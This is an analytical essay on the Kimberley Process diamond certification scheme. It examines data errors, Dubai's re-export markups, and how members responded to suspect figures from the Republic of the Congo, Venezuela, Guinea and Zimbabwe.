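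Even if the trade records of every pair of countries matched perfectly, they would not reveal the main fraud. If a dealer passes off smuggled stones as local before the first export, the exporting and importing governments will both record the shipment correctly but give a false origin for the stones. Catching this requires checking whether the exporting country could have mined them.

### Comparing exports with production

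A country can export more diamonds in a single year than it mines and imports, by selling from stock, but it can't do so indefinitely. Angola mined 3.9 million carats more than it exported in 2024, then exported 1.9 million carats more than it mined in 2025. Its exports averaged $143 a carat in 2024 and $97 in 2025, as if its sellers had exported the more valuable stones first and kept the cheaper ones in stock until the next year.

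Stocks could also explain why Zimbabwe exported 7.8 million carats in 2024 after mining 5.3 million, and why Lesotho exported 1.24 million after mining 0.70 million. Neither country imported any rough diamonds. But Lesotho reported producing 695,888.15 carats in both 2024 and 2025, according to the Kimberley Process' *Global Summary* for 2025. Two years' production is very unlikely to match to the hundredth of a carat, so at least one of the figures is almost certainly wrong.

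For industrial mines, the best check is to compare the government's figures with what the mining companies report. Botswana's 2024 figures show that this check works well, but that the scheme doesn't reliably make it before publication. In May 2025 the Kimberley Process published production of 28.2 million carats for Botswana, up 12% on the year before, and Rapaport's *Russia Still Largest Rough Producer by Value in 2024* reported the increase. But in April the Bank of Botswana had put the 2024 output of Debswana, which mines nearly all the country's diamonds, at 17.9 million carats, according to The Botswana Gazette's *Diamond Gloom Deepens as Debswana Output Drops 31%*.

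The scheme later cut Botswana's total to 18.1 million carats, the figure now on the Kimberley Process' *Botswana* page. The error seems to lie in the second half of the year, for which the Kimberley Process' *Global Summary* listed 18.3 million carats. Someone may have entered an annual total in a half-year box, since that figure is close to the corrected total for the whole year. The correction to Botswana's total accounts for the entire change in the 2024 world production figure, which was revised from 118.0 million carats to 107.9 million.

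The correction may not have fixed the value of Botswana's 2024 production, which now averages $75 a carat, compared with $131 in 2023 and $128 in 2025. GJEPC's *Russia Still Leads in Rough Diamond Output, But Botswana's Value Jumps 45%* took the 2025 rebound as a sign that Botswana was recovering larger or better stones. That's possible, but if the first-half figures stand, the revised second-half average is only about $57 a carat, an extraordinary drop between two normal years. Malunga, in *Botswana Loses Diamond Crown to Angola*, reported that Angola had overtaken Botswana in value for the first time since the statistics began. The two countries were only about $50 million apart, so that result depends on Botswana's doubtful average price.

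The scheme had made a similar mistake ten years earlier. In July 2015 it published world production for 2014 as 188 million carats, then corrected the total to 124.8 million. In *Has De Beers unveiled deep KP mistake?*, the diamond industry analyst Golan wrote that the apparent cause was a mistaken tripling of Botswana's second-half production, with a similar error in Russia's. He argued that the total was so far out that somebody should have noticed before publication, and suggested giving the scheme a small research unit. The 2024 error suggests his argument still holds.

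Riverbed diggers don't publish company reports, but geology can still show that a country with no diamond deposits isn't the origin of the diamonds it exports. It gives a much less precise answer about how much a country with deposits can produce. Suppose surveyors estimate that 5,000 to 10,000 people dig in a region and that each finds 5 to 10 carats a year. Annual production could then be anywhere from 25,000 to 100,000 carats. If the true figure were 40,000, dealers could add 50,000 smuggled carats and the total would still fall within that range.

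Some governments' production figures aren't independent of their export figures. In 2024 Sierra Leone reported producing 573,982.91 carats worth $103,088,098.50 and exporting exactly the same weight and value. Tanzania's and Mali's figures also match to the cent. Officials in these countries presumably count diamonds only when they leave and record the result as production too. If so, comparing production with exports can't reveal foreign stones, because any that reach the export office are also counted as production.

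Price per carat gives a rough indication of where stones come from. In 2025 the average was $344 in Namibia and $5 in the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC), so a large batch of Congolese stones recorded as Namibian would lower Namibia's average. The measure is much less reliable for small producers. Brazil's production averaged $867 a carat in the first half of 2024 and $98 in the second, but the first half's output was only 5,935 carats, so a handful of exceptional stones could have caused the whole difference. A dealer could also disguise smuggled diamonds by choosing ones that resemble the local output.

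Production figures can be too low as well as too high. Golan compared the scheme's corrected total for 2014 with De Beers's estimate of world production, 142 million carats, which was 13.8% higher. Most of the difference was in the DRC. De Beers may have overestimated, but it had people close to the diggings, and Golan thought they might be seeing illicit production that officials missed. Stones that no government records at the mine could later enter legal trade as another country's production, or they could stay out of legal trade altogether.

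### Dubai and the trading-hub problem

The UAE has no diamond mines, yet in 2025 it accounted for 34% of the world's rough exports by weight. Its imports grew from 28 million carats in 2004 to 83 million in 2024, according to the Kimberley Process's *United Arab Emirates* page. Nearly all of this trade goes through Dubai.

A trading hub makes diamonds harder to trace even if everyone in it is honest. A Dubai dealer might buy parcels from Angola, the DRC and Sierra Leone, each with a certificate naming its origin. The dealer sorts the stones by size, colour and quality, because cutters want batches of similar stones, and each new batch may contain diamonds from all three countries. The core document requires a certificate to name a country of origin only when all the stones in the parcel come from the same country. The UAE therefore issues a new certificate for a mixed parcel, listing the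 UAE as the provenance.

The certificate counts show the scale of this re-sorting. In 2024 the UAE received 5,284 certificates and issued 15,305, almost three times as many. The average parcel weighed about 15,700 carats when it arrived and 5,600 when it left. An importer in India can confirm that a parcel came from Dubai, and the two countries' figures will match in a mirror comparison. But neither record links the stones to the mines they came from. Only the dealer's own books might do that, if the dealer kept them properly and an inspector asked to see them.

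The price of the diamonds also rises in Dubai. They arrived at an average of $87.67 a carat in 2024 and left at $114.75, which is 31% more. The total weight of exports was close to that of imports, so most of the stones that arrived presumably left again. In dollars, the UAE exported $2.5 billion more than it imported. Other places where about as many carats leave as arrive had smaller increases, or none:

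| 2024 | Carats exported as share of carats imported | Import value per carat | Export value per carat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 103% | $87.67 | $114.75 | +31% |
| European Union | 106% | $117.43 | $108.19 | −8% |
| China | 91% | $76.48 | $90.18 | +18% |
| Switzerland | 96% | $188.50 | $194.99 | +3% |
| Belarus | 98% | $62.53 | $62.37 | 0% |

The UAE's exports were worth at least 24% more per carat, on average, than its imports in every year from 2004 to 2024. The gap was 86% in 2004 and 32% in 2025.

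Critics suspect transfer pricing, in which related companies choose the price at which they trade with each other. A company that buys diamonds in an African country can sell them cheaply to an affiliate in Dubai, which resells them at the full price. The profit then appears in Dubai, and the African government collects less tax. Golan identified the motive as a 50-year tax amnesty offered to companies by the Dubai Multi Commodities Centre, the free zone that houses the trade. He calculated a markup of 43.5% in Dubai for 2014, against about 5.5% in Belgium and 10% in Switzerland, and called the excess an "alleged transfer of value".

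The UAE's public case is based on the services that Dubai offers. Dubai Media Office's *DMCC announces record USD 41.7bn diamond trade in 2025* credits the city's infrastructure, regulatory certainty and access to finance. These are reasons to trade in Dubai, but they explain higher prices only if traders there add value to the diamonds. Traders may well do so by sorting them. An unsorted parcel from a mine sells at a discount because buyers must take stones they don't want, and sorting it into lots for competing bidders can raise the total price.

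Sorting probably explains part of the markup, but it is less convincing as an explanation for all of it, because Antwerp's dealers also sort diamonds and the European Union's average price fell. However, the two hubs don't handle the same goods, and averages can shift when traders hold back some kinds of stone. To separate the effect of better sorting from that of tax avoidance, an investigator would need the prices of individual sales and the names of the companies' owners, which country totals don't include.

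Transfer pricing weakens the scheme's monitoring, even though it doesn't make a diamond a conflict diamond. If exporters routinely understate the value of their parcels, a low price per carat no longer stands out, and a parcel that contains better stones from a neighbouring country can pass at the usual price. A government that questioned the pattern would also have to raise it with the UAE, a powerful member that has belonged to both the statistics and monitoring working groups since 2003 and chaired the scheme in 2024 and 2025.

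Clerical errors make the trade harder to trace. The Kimberley Process page on the UAE lists the country's 2020 exports as 63,459,794.90 carats worth $63,459,794.90. Someone copied the weight into the value column, and the listed price of $98.88 per carat implies a true value of about $6.3 billion. The same page has identical import values for 2013 and 2014. For 2025, Dubai's media office reports trade in 205.2 million carats of natural rough, while the UAE's Kimberley imports and exports add up to 180.8 million. The larger figure may include sales within Dubai, which need no certificate because the stones cross no border.

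### What outside comparisons found in 2006 and 2007

*Conflict Diamonds* (US Government Accountability Office, 2006) examined how the United States applied the scheme. The Clean Diamond Trade Act, the 2003 law that put the scheme into effect there, required the study. The office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, used United Nations trade data to analyse and reconcile the country's Kimberley figures. According to JCK, the office recommended that the government improve the accuracy of its trade data, tighten its import and export procedures, and more closely supervise the US Kimberley Process Authority, an industry body that manages the country's certificates.

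Global Witness' *The US diamond sector* concluded more harshly that conflict diamonds might be entering the United States because of major weaknesses in US controls. It noted that officials physically inspected very few shipments and relied mainly on risk analysis. Many of the US figures therefore came from paperwork that nobody had checked against the stones. The agencies responded by promising to inspect shipments, collect better data and send confirmations to foreign exporting authorities. If one of the richest members had these problems three years after the scheme began, poorer members' records were unlikely to be much better.

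A year later Global Witness looked for trade that the Kimberley statistics would miss because they cover only trade between members. For *Loopholes in the Kimberley Process*, it searched Comtrade, a UN database of customs figures, for members trading rough diamonds with non-members from 2004 to 2006. Excluding countries with only one diamond transaction left 29, of which 20 were members. Another 15 members had not reported any diamond trade to the database.

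They found $10.2 million of apparently illegal trade, $8.2 million of it in 2005. Nearly $8.3 million involved the Republic of the Congo, which the scheme had removed in July 2004. Among the trading centres, India had the largest amount ($2.9 million), followed by the United States ($2.4 million) and Hong Kong ($1.7 million). Global Witness thought the true total was probably much higher, because smugglers don't file customs declarations.

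Some of the $10.2 million may not have been illegal. Global Witness warned that clerks might have chosen the Republic of the Congo when they meant its larger neighbour, the DRC, or entered "MX" for a parcel of mixed origin, which would have recorded it as a shipment from Mexico. It also noted that Comtrade records a diamond's origin, while Kimberley figures record its provenance. A Congolese stone that left the country legally before July 2004 could therefore appear in a later year as an import from the Republic of the Congo, even if it came from Antwerp with a valid certificate.

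The sum was also tiny compared with the legal trade, which reached $35 billion in 2006 alone. It is decent evidence that some members were careless about trading with a country they had just expelled, but weak evidence about how many conflict diamonds got through.

The search also found a possible way around the scheme. The Republic of the Congo, Uganda and Zambia exported $4.7 million of polished diamonds to members over the three years but imported only $35,424 worth, and Global Witness knew of no polishing industry in any of the three countries. It thought traders had most likely labelled rough diamonds as polished, because polished stones need no certificate. But two-thirds of the total was a single Swiss entry for imports from Uganda in 2004, so much of the pattern could come from one large mistake, which a customs officer could have confirmed or ruled out by opening the parcel.

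Global Witness asked the Kimberley Process to compare its figures with outside sources regularly and to have independent analysts review them. Outside data also contain errors, as "MX" shows, but they are less likely to contain the same errors as the Kimberley Process figures. A quick check against the central bank's report would have revealed Botswana's extra ten million carats before the scheme published them.

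## Republic of the Congo, Venezuela and Guinea: three responses to implausible or missing data

Botswana's extra ten million carats were easy to correct because its government had no reason to defend a mistake. Members have more difficulty when a doubtful figure may hide smuggling and the government that supplied it denies this. In 2004, the members removed the Republic of the Congo five weeks after an inspection. Venezuela stopped reporting in 2005, and the members took more than three years to agree on an arrangement under which it suspended its own trade. Guinea's exports grew more than sixfold between 2006 and 2008, and the members agreed to monitor them more closely.

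### Republic of the Congo: exports without mines

The Republic of the Congo, across the Congo River from the much larger DRC, mines few diamonds but exported many for years. Belgium recorded imports of 7.6 million carats from it in 1996 and 5.4 million in 2001, according to Partnership Africa Canada's *Diamonds and Human Security Annual Review 2009*. The members still admitted the country in 2003 because its regulations met the requirements on paper.

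For 2003, the Kimberley Process database shows the Republic of the Congo exporting 4,686,774 carats but producing and importing none. Africa Confidential's *Caught out* (2004) estimated its actual production at about 50,000 carats a year, which would mean the country exported about 94 times what it mined.

The scheme sent a review mission from 31 May to 4 June 2004, with the government's consent. Abbey Chikane, chairman of the South African Diamond Board, led a team from governments, industry and campaign groups. Global Witness explained that the team was to compare the country's exports with what it could produce and to examine its controls. Balint-Kurti (2004), in *Congo Suspended From World*, reported the confidential findings for the Associated Press. The investigators concluded that almost all of the 5.2 million carats the country put on the market each year came from its neighbours.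 Officials had sent the stones through Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates to avoid the stricter checks in Antwerp.

The investigators also found that the officials declared gem-quality stones in Switzerland at an average of 98 US cents a carat, when the average market price was $75.90. The real gap was probably smaller, since many of the stones came from the DRC, whose diamonds are cheaper than average. But even the DRC's exports averaged about $26 a carat in 2008, so 98 cents was hardly credible for gems. The investigators thought the officials undervalued the stones to evade taxes and hide revenue.

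On 9 July, five weeks after the team left, the scheme's Canadian chair, Tim Martin, announced the removal of the Republic of the Congo. He said the country "cannot account for the origin of large quantities of rough diamonds" that it was exporting. The European Commission then amended its regulation to take the country off the list of approved trading partners. The government in Brazzaville called the decision arbitrary. Louis-Marie Djama, a mining ministry official, accused other members, particularly the DRC, of conspiring against it.

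After its removal, the Republic of the Congo could still legally trade diamonds with other non-members, including Lebanon, which had also lost its membership in 2004. In July 2005 Global Witness (2005) reported that Lebanese customs had recorded $156 million of rough diamonds from the Republic of the Congo. That is more than five times the $29.7 million at which Brazzaville had valued all its diamond exports for 2003, which supports the charge of undervaluation even if the Lebanese figure covers more than one year. Lebanon wanted to rejoin the scheme, which gave members some leverage over this trade too.

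### Why the members could agree to remove it

The strength of the evidence mattered most, and it didn't depend on a precise estimate of how many diamonds the Republic of the Congo could mine. Even if the country had produced ten times Africa Confidential's figure, its exports would still have been nine times its output. Its government had reported no imports that might explain the difference and had no explanation when the members asked.

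The Republic of the Congo's removal also did little harm to anyone else. Its declared exports for 2003 equalled about 0.3% of 2004 world production by value, though about 3% by weight. Buyers who had been getting DRC stones through Brazzaville could in principle get them from the DRC itself, which stood to gain the tax. Victor Kasongo, the head of the DRC's diamond regulator, welcomed the ban, and in Balint-Kurti's report only Brazzaville's own mining ministry defends the country.

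The scheme was also only eighteen months old and still had to establish its credibility. Global Witness said the removal showed that it had "teeth", and the members repeated the word approvingly in their 2006 review. But the same review found that they still hadn't agreed on procedures for removing a member in significant non-compliance. The Kimberley Process had used its formal dispute provisions only in this case, so members would have to decide the next one from a single precedent, without agreed criteria.

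### The way back in

To rejoin the scheme, the Republic of the Congo had to show better internal controls and arrange an independent assessment of how many diamonds it could mine. The assessment would give members a figure to check its future exports against. France's geological survey, the Bureau de Recherches Géologiques et Minières, did the assessment, and the scheme's diamond experts reported on it to the November 2006 plenary.

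A review team visited in 2007 and found significant progress. Karel Kovanda, the European Commission official who chaired the scheme that year, told Reuters the country was "almost there", the New Zealand Herald reported. Members readmitted the country that November, at the end of a four-day meeting in Brussels, according to Diamond World's *Republic of Congo readmitted into KP*. It had been outside the scheme for three years and four months.

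Exclusion seems to have worked. In 2008 the country exported 36,737 carats, less than 1% of its 2003 total. The smuggled stones may have left the DRC by another route, but they were no longer leaving Brazzaville with a Kimberley certificate.

The members did less well at keeping the benchmark they had asked for, the geological survey's figure. By 2009, Partnership Africa Canada could find no report of the 2007 visit and nothing else of substance about the country, even on the members-only website. Reported production had risen from 22,000 carats in 2007 to 110,000 in 2008, more than twice Africa Confidential's old estimate. The increase may have been real, since the country was starting up a legal industry. The obvious way for members to check was to compare it with the survey's figure, if they could find it.

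### Venezuela: a member that stopped reporting

Venezuela was a founding member and met its commitments for about a year. It issued the regulations in May 2003, supplied its trade and production figures, and filed an annual report in 2004. According to Other Facets' *Venezuela Shames Kimberley* (2008), an issue of Partnership Africa Canada's newsletter, the government split its mines ministry in two in January 2005. It sent no statistics after the first quarter of that year, filed no further annual reports, and had stopped issuing Kimberley certificates by mid-2005.

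The newsletter's account is hard to reconcile with the official record. In November 2006 the Kimberley Process told the United Nations that all Participants had submitted their statistics for 2005 and their annual reports. A return for a single quarter might have counted as submitting statistics, but that wouldn't explain the claim about annual reports. The newsletter is more convincing, because that month's plenary called for a review mission to Venezuela and agreed to publish the names of members that habitually failed to send figures. But anyone who relied on the public report would have thought that every member had submitted its data.

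Through 2005 and 2006, the Kimberley Process committees on monitoring, statistics and membership emailed and wrote to the Venezuelan government, and diplomats also raised the matter, but nobody replied. Meanwhile, according to Other Facets' *Massive Brazilian Diamond Fraud* (2006), Partnership Africa Canada had called for Venezuela and Brazil to be expelled unless they complied immediately.

In October 2006 the group sent its own investigators. They watched miners at work around Icabarú, in the south-east, and visited diamond dealers in Santa Elena de Uairén, near the borders with Brazil and Guyana. They estimated production at about 150,000 carats a year. IMPACT, as the group is now called, gives a range of up to 200,000 carats, worth as much as $20 million. Official exports since 2003 came to 33,000 carats, with none in the previous two years. The group concluded that smugglers were now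 taking the country's entire production abroad, mostly through Brazil to Guyana. In its report, the group blamed high taxes, ineffective currency controls and incompetent officials for driving the dealers underground, according to Kaieteur News (2008).

If Venezuela was already producing 150,000 carats a year in 2003 and 2004, when its reports were still arriving on time, it legally exported only about 11% of its output in those years. The other members could easily see that the reports had stopped, but the earlier reports may also have left out most of the diamonds.

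Much of this evidence comes from one organisation that was campaigning for Venezuela's expulsion, but other sources support it. A joint report by Global Witness and Partnership Africa Canada cited the arrests of Venezuelan smugglers in Brazil and the work of journalists in Venezuela. The government said that mining had stopped, which it could easily have proved by letting a team visit the mines.

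### Two years of arguing over a visit

Venezuela didn't consent to the mission the plenary had called for. During 2007 the European Commission, as chair, approached Venezuelan diplomats in Brussels and told Partnership Africa Canada that it should not have published its findings. The membership committee spent a year discussing penalties short of expulsion and agreed on none.

An Angolan delegate, Alberto Fançony, made the first contact with Venezuela in more than two years when he took a detour there on his way to the June 2007 meeting in Brussels. He persuaded the vice-minister of mines, Iván Hernández, to attend. Hernández said his country had produced no diamonds for over a year, and that a mission to check would infringe its sovereignty. In November, at the plenary that readmitted the Republic of the Congo, African delegations pressed him again, and he agreed to a visit in the first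 quarter of 2008. No visit took place that quarter. The members then set a start date of 6 May, which also passed without word from the Venezuelan government.

In Ghana, by contrast, foreign experts examined all of the country's diamond exports in 2007 for conflict stones from Côte d'Ivoire and found none. Some members argued that it was reasonable to treat Venezuela differently, because its smuggled stones probably weren't financing a war. Ian Smillie, Partnership Africa Canada's research coordinator, replied that Russian and Canadian stones probably weren't either, and the scheme still held those countries to its standards.

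Smillie had the better argument about the rules. The minimum requirements don't exempt countries at peace, and smugglers who pass off Venezuelan stones as Guyanese can use the same route for stones from elsewhere. But with only a handful of volunteer experts, it was sensible to send them to Ghana first. The members could have investigated Ghana urgently and also set a deadline for Venezuela.

A team finally went to Venezuela in October 2008, but Partnership Africa Canada says the government chose the team's members and programme. Civil society was barred for the first time in the scheme's history. The team didn't visit the mining areas or the border towns, and it reported essentially what its hosts had told it.

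In November 2008 Venezuela announced that it would suspend itself from the scheme and halt diamond production and trade for at least two years while it reorganised the industry. The other members agreed. Venezuela remained a Participant, and they did not have to vote to expel it. In a March 2009 letter Namibia, which chaired the scheme that year, praised the arrangement as an example of "mutual inclusiveness".

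### What happened after the suspension

Early in 2009 Venezuela's state mining company renewed the leases of five mining cooperatives near Santa Elena for ten years, which was odd if the government wanted mining to stop. Investigators from Partnership Africa Canada returned to Santa Elena in May and found traders still buying and selling diamonds for the illegal cross-border trade. A month later a Venezuelan diplomat told a Kimberley Process meeting in Windhoek that production and exports had stopped.

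The group also looked for the missing stones in Guyana's export files. Guyana's unusually strict rules require a signed weekly production sheet for every diamond in a parcel. One parcel, exported on 30 January 2009, included stones from a jig, a machine that separates diamonds from gravel. The jig averaged 18 carats a week in the months before and after, but its sheets showed 424 carats a week for three weeks in January. Partnership Africa Canada thought the extra stones were almost certainly Venezuelan, and heard that blank signed sheets sold for $1 per carat in Georgetown, Guyana's capital. Guyana's mining regulator agreed that the numbers were suspicious, but admitted that nobody had checked the site and that the parcel had left the country.

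This is fairly strong evidence of false paperwork. It's weaker evidence that the stones came from Venezuela, since a Guyanese miner hiding where he had dug would need the same false sheets. An inspector could have narrowed down the explanations by visiting the jig in January. The regulator did make such a visit to check another suspicious set of figures, but its team arrived after the supposed boom had ended.

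Smuggling continued until at least 2012. That August, *The Venezuela-Guyana Blood Diamond Trail* in Caracas Chronicles discussed Girish Gupta's investigation for Time. A trader in Santa Elena told Gupta that the Kimberley Process had made it "a little bit more difficult" to smuggle diamonds and get them certified, but that people still did it. In 2013, five years after suspending itself, Venezuela still had to host a review mission before the plenary would let it participate fully.

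Expelling Venezuela would probably have had little effect on the flow of its diamonds. Removing the Republic of the Congo closed official channels that had carried millions of carats, but Venezuela had no official exports to lose. A Venezuelan stone without a certificate was already illegal in every member country, whatever Venezuela's status in the Kimberley Process.

A small market share and few allies cannot fully explain the Republic of the Congo's removal. Venezuela's diamond trade was also small, and by 2007 even friendly delegates were urging it to comply, but it was not expelled. The Republic of the Congo had let a team in, and the team's findings gave members an official basis for acting. Venezuela kept inspectors out for two years, so its critics had to rely on a campaign group's report.

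Partnership Africa Canada had a good answer to those who thought expelling Venezuela was pointless. It said the scheme carried less weight in Guyana because Guyana had watched the other members accept a false statement from Venezuela. The group had called for expulsion in 2006, stepped back in 2007 in the hope that engagement would work, and renewed the call in May 2008 after Venezuela missed the second date.

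### Guinea: six times as many carats

Guinea never stopped sending figures. Its 2008 figures, though, were hard to believe:

| Year | Exports (carats) | Value | Value per carat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 692,995 | $47.2 million | $68.12 |
| 2005 | 523,774 | $55.8 million | $106.48 |
| 2006 | 468,122 | $42.9 million | $91.68 |
| 2007 | 1,009,732 | $50.2 million | $49.71 |
| 2008 | 3,097,360 | $66.7 million | $21.54 |

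Between 2006 and 2008, the weight of Guinea's exports rose by 562%, while their value rose by only 55%. If its ordinary trade had stayed the same, the additional 2.6 million carats averaged about $9 each. So Guinea had either started selling large amounts of very cheap stones or declared better ones at very low prices.

Guinea borders Côte d'Ivoire, where rebels were still mining diamonds, so campaigners suspected smuggling. But the scheme's 2006 review estimated that the main rebel-held fields produced about 200,000 carats a year. Even if that output had since doubled, it could explain only a small part of the increase. Conflict diamonds might still have been passing through Guinea, but most of the increase would need another explanation. One possibility is cheap industrial stones from Zimbabwe, since Other Facets' *Plenary 2009* (2009) reported that some had turned up in neighbouring Sierra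 Leone. Other possibilities are a new deposit, a data-entry error and money laundering, which some press reports alleged.

Comparing Guinea's exports with its production wouldn't have helped much. The newsletter described a 600% rise in diamond production over three years, so the production figures had evidently risen along with the exports. Unlike the Republic of the Congo, Guinea has substantial diamond deposits, so its government could claim that diggers had found more diamonds. Someone had to visit the diggings to find out whether thousands more people were working there.

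The scheme sent a team of nine, nearly twice the usual number, to Guinea in August 2008. According to Partnership Africa Canada, the team spent less than two hours outside Conakry, the capital, which is almost a thousand kilometres from the diamond fields. A previous team had visited in April 2005 and described the control system as "dormant or implemented in an incomplete way". Since then, false Guinean certificates had appeared in several countries, and diamond exporters had complained that the anti-fraud brigade was little more than an extortion ring. Guinean officials denied that smuggling or illegal mining was a problem.

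In June 2009 Global Witness (2009) and six other groups complained that the team still hadn't finished its report. It was ready in July, eleven months after the visit. By then Guinea's president had died, soldiers had seized power, and the new rulers had arrested several former mines ministers on suspicion of embezzlement, so the report described a government that no longer existed. The team had also made its only visit before the year-end figures were available, when nobody yet knew how large the jump would be.

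The coup of December 2008 can't fully explain the delay. Under the 2006 deadlines, the team's draft and the government's comments were both due by about the end of October. The newsletter Other Facets gave general reasons for late and poor reviews: reviewers were volunteers whose own governments or organisations paid their costs, some had conflicts of interest, and nobody coordinated the teams properly. These could plausibly have delayed the Guinea review, but Other Facets didn't say which of them applied.

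The complaints had some effect. At a meeting in Windhoek that June, members took steps to address the questions about Guinea's figures, according to Global Witness (2009). In November the plenary agreed on measures to monitor Guinea's exports more closely, and Guinea stayed in the scheme. Global Witness listed the measures among the meeting's more encouraging results.

### Failure to detect and failure to act

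The delays came at different stages in the three countries:

| Country | Warning | Inspection | Decision | Time from inspection to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republic of the Congo | 4.7 million carats exported in 2003, none mined or imported | 31 May to 4 June 2004 | Removal, 9 July 2004 | 5 weeks |
| Venezuela | No figures after the first quarter of 2005 | October 2008 | Self-suspension, November 2008 | About a month |
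| Guinea | Exports doubled in 2007 and tripled in 2008 | August 2008 | Closer monitoring, November 2009 | About 15 months |

In Guinea, the Kimberley Process failed mainly at detection. The statistics showed that something was wrong, but the team that went to find the cause didn't get near the mines. In 2009 the members couldn't have said whether the cause was smuggling, dishonest valuation or a clerical error, so expelling Guinea would have been hard to justify. A team with money to travel, a programme that its hosts didn't control and an enforced deadline might have found the cause by the end of 2008.

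By November 2006 the members had the essential facts about Venezuela. They knew that the government had stopped reporting, and they had a campaign group's detailed account of the smuggling, from people who had been to Santa Elena. They could have acted on the missing reports and the refusal to admit a team, which were both beyond dispute, even if they were perhaps right not to act on the campaign group's account alone. More inspectors would not have helped while Venezuela was refusing to let any in.

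A poor inspection can also make it easier for members not to act. The October 2008 visit could hardly have confirmed the smuggling, because the team didn't go where the smugglers were. But it allowed members to say that a visit had taken place, and within weeks they accepted Venezuela's promise to stop trading. Members who want to avoid a confrontation have little reason to insist on a thorough visit.

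One remedy for inaction is to decide the consequences in advance. The members could have agreed, for example, that a country loses its right to trade after four missing quarterly returns and regains it when the returns arrive. They would have needed consensus only once, to adopt the rule, and Venezuela couldn't have blocked each later step by staying silent. In 2006 they agreed only to publish the names of habitual offenders. In 2008 they accepted that they could suspend a member for serious non-compliance, but they didn't define the term, so any government facing suspension could still argue that its conduct didn't qualify.

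## Zimbabwe, 2007 to 2011: a finding of non-compliance without suspension

The members had no clear finding to act on in Guinea, because the team that went there never got near the diggings, but they had one in Zimbabwe. In the summer of 2009 a Kimberley Process team watched soldiers supervise illegal digging at Marange, a diamond field near the Mozambican border, and recommended suspension. The members agreed that there were credible signs of serious non-compliance, but they let Zimbabwe stay and then spent two years arguing over when Marange could export.

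### Two five-day inspections

Diggers rushed to Marange in September 2006. By mid-December there were 15,000 to 20,000 of them, according to Partnership Africa Canada's *Zimbabwe, Diamonds and the Wrong Side of History* (2009), and the police had expelled the company that held the exploration rights. The police began to regain control early in 2007, and the government received a routine review visit that May.

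Russia led the 2007 team. The European Commission (2007) listed the other members as Norway, South Africa, the World Diamond Council and Partnership Africa Canada, and dated the visit 29 May to 2 June. Golan (2007), in *KP Team Visiting Zimbabwe Following Smuggling Reports (Updated)*, identified Ernie Blom, president of the World Federation of Diamond Bourses, as one of the industry experts.

The team inspected Marange from a helicopter. It saw overgrown pits and two men running for cover, and concluded that little illegal mining continued. It also visited River Ranch, a mine in the south, where it heard that a court case had stopped exports and that the stones were in a locked safe. According to Crisis Group's *Time to Rethink the Kimberley Process* (2010), the team concluded that Zimbabwe met the minimum requirements and recommended some improvements to the country's certification system.

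The view from the helicopter may have been accurate, since Crisis Group dates the return of large numbers of diggers to late 2008, more than a year after the visit. But nobody can tell from the air where the diamonds already mined have gone, and Zimbabwe's own figures were a reason to check. For 2006 it reported producing 1,046,025 carats and exporting 264,585, so roughly 780,000 carats should have been in storage somewhere in Zimbabwe. Murowa, a mine run by Rio Tinto, could account for about 90% of the exports.

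In October 2008 the government sent more than 800 soldiers to clear the field. *Diamonds in the Rough* (Human Rights Watch, 2009) put the number killed at more than 200. The soldiers then ran the diggings and forced villagers to work to a duty roster. Ten children told the organisation's researchers that soldiers had made them work too, for up to 11 hours a day. Obert Mpofu, the mines minister, told parliament that, according to the police, diggers had murdered one another. However, the deputy mayor of Mutare, the nearest city, confirmed that officials had asked for land to bury 83 people. He said he had been told that 78 of them had died in the diamond fields and the others of cholera.

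Global Witness and Partnership Africa Canada called for Zimbabwe's removal that December. Some governments answered that the Kimberley Process was not a human rights organisation, that nobody had proved smuggling, and that Zimbabwe had passed an inspection only 18 months earlier. Partnership Africa Canada, which had itself taken part in that inspection, complained that the members had failed to notice the second diamond rush.

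The governments' point about smuggling was weak even then. In October, Dubai customs officers had found 53,500 carats wrapped around the body of a Zimbabwean traveller, and the stones in their photograph looked like Marange's. About 90% of Marange diamonds are coarse, dark pebbles, and the scheme's experts said nobody could mistake these for stones from another deposit. According to Partnership Africa Canada, the United Arab Emirates did not tell the other members about the seizure.

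In March 2009 Bernhard Esau of Namibia, who chaired the scheme that year, took a delegation to Zimbabwe. It visited the diamond fields on 17 March, according to *Harare Accused of Brutal Crackdown on Diamond Prospectors* (2009). Esau urged the government to end the violence but argued against suspension, which he thought would make Zimbabwe's problems worse without stopping the smuggling. The federation of diamond bourses acted sooner, telling its members in April not to trade in Marange stones.

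The full review mission lasted five days, like the 2007 visit, and ran from 30 June to 4 July 2009. Kpandel Fiya, Liberia's deputy mines minister, led a team of ten that included American and Namibian officials as well as people from industry and civil society. Cecilia Gardner, one of the industry members, said in JCK's *Report from Zimbabwe* that the government had arranged all the team's meetings and cooperated completely.

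This team went into the fields and talked to people who lived nearby. It documented the stories of tens of victims, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Watchdog slams abuse at Zim diamond mines* (2009). In VOA Zimbabwe's *Kimberly Process Team Cites "Horrific" Violence in Zimbabwe Diamond Field*, Fiya described wounds and scars from batons and dog bites, and told Mpofu that he had lived through Liberia's civil war himself.

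*Final KP Review Mission Report Calls Zimbabwe to Suspend Self from KP* (Golan, 2009) summarised the report the team submitted to members that November. The team had seen soldiers using civilians to mine illegally, and three soldiers overseeing diggers washing gravel. It had collected first-hand accounts of killings and testimony about rape. Witnesses consistently told it that Marange's diamonds left through Mozambique, which was not a member. The team also judged that parts of the government were directly involved, and that other members should therefore treat the smuggling as Zimbabwe's own doing rather than merely a crime it had failed to prevent.

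The team asked Zimbabwe to acknowledge its non-compliance and stop trading voluntarily. It also advised the members to consider suspending the country for at least six months, or until a new team found that it met the minimum requirements. The Zimbabwean reported that the team wanted the army withdrawn, mining stopped, and the soldiers and police investigated.

The second team found much more than the first in the same number of days. Conditions had become far worse, and campaigners and journalists had spent months publishing evidence, so the second team knew what to look for. It also interviewed victims, who could describe what had happened before it arrived, which a helicopter crew cannot see.

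### The missing carats

The 2009 team also used statistics, and found gaps of 205,845 carats in 2007 and 470,084 carats in 2008, or 30% and 59% of Zimbabwe's production. Golan reported the 2008 figure as diamonds that smugglers were suspected of taking out of the country.

The 2007 gap is exactly the difference between the production and exports that Zimbabwe reported for that year, so it shows only that the government recorded producing diamonds that it did not record exporting. Those diamonds could have been in a vault. Most stones that soldiers or diggers took straight to Mozambique would never have entered the production figures, so they wouldn't appear in the gap. The team had good evidence of smuggling, but it came mainly from what its members saw and heard.

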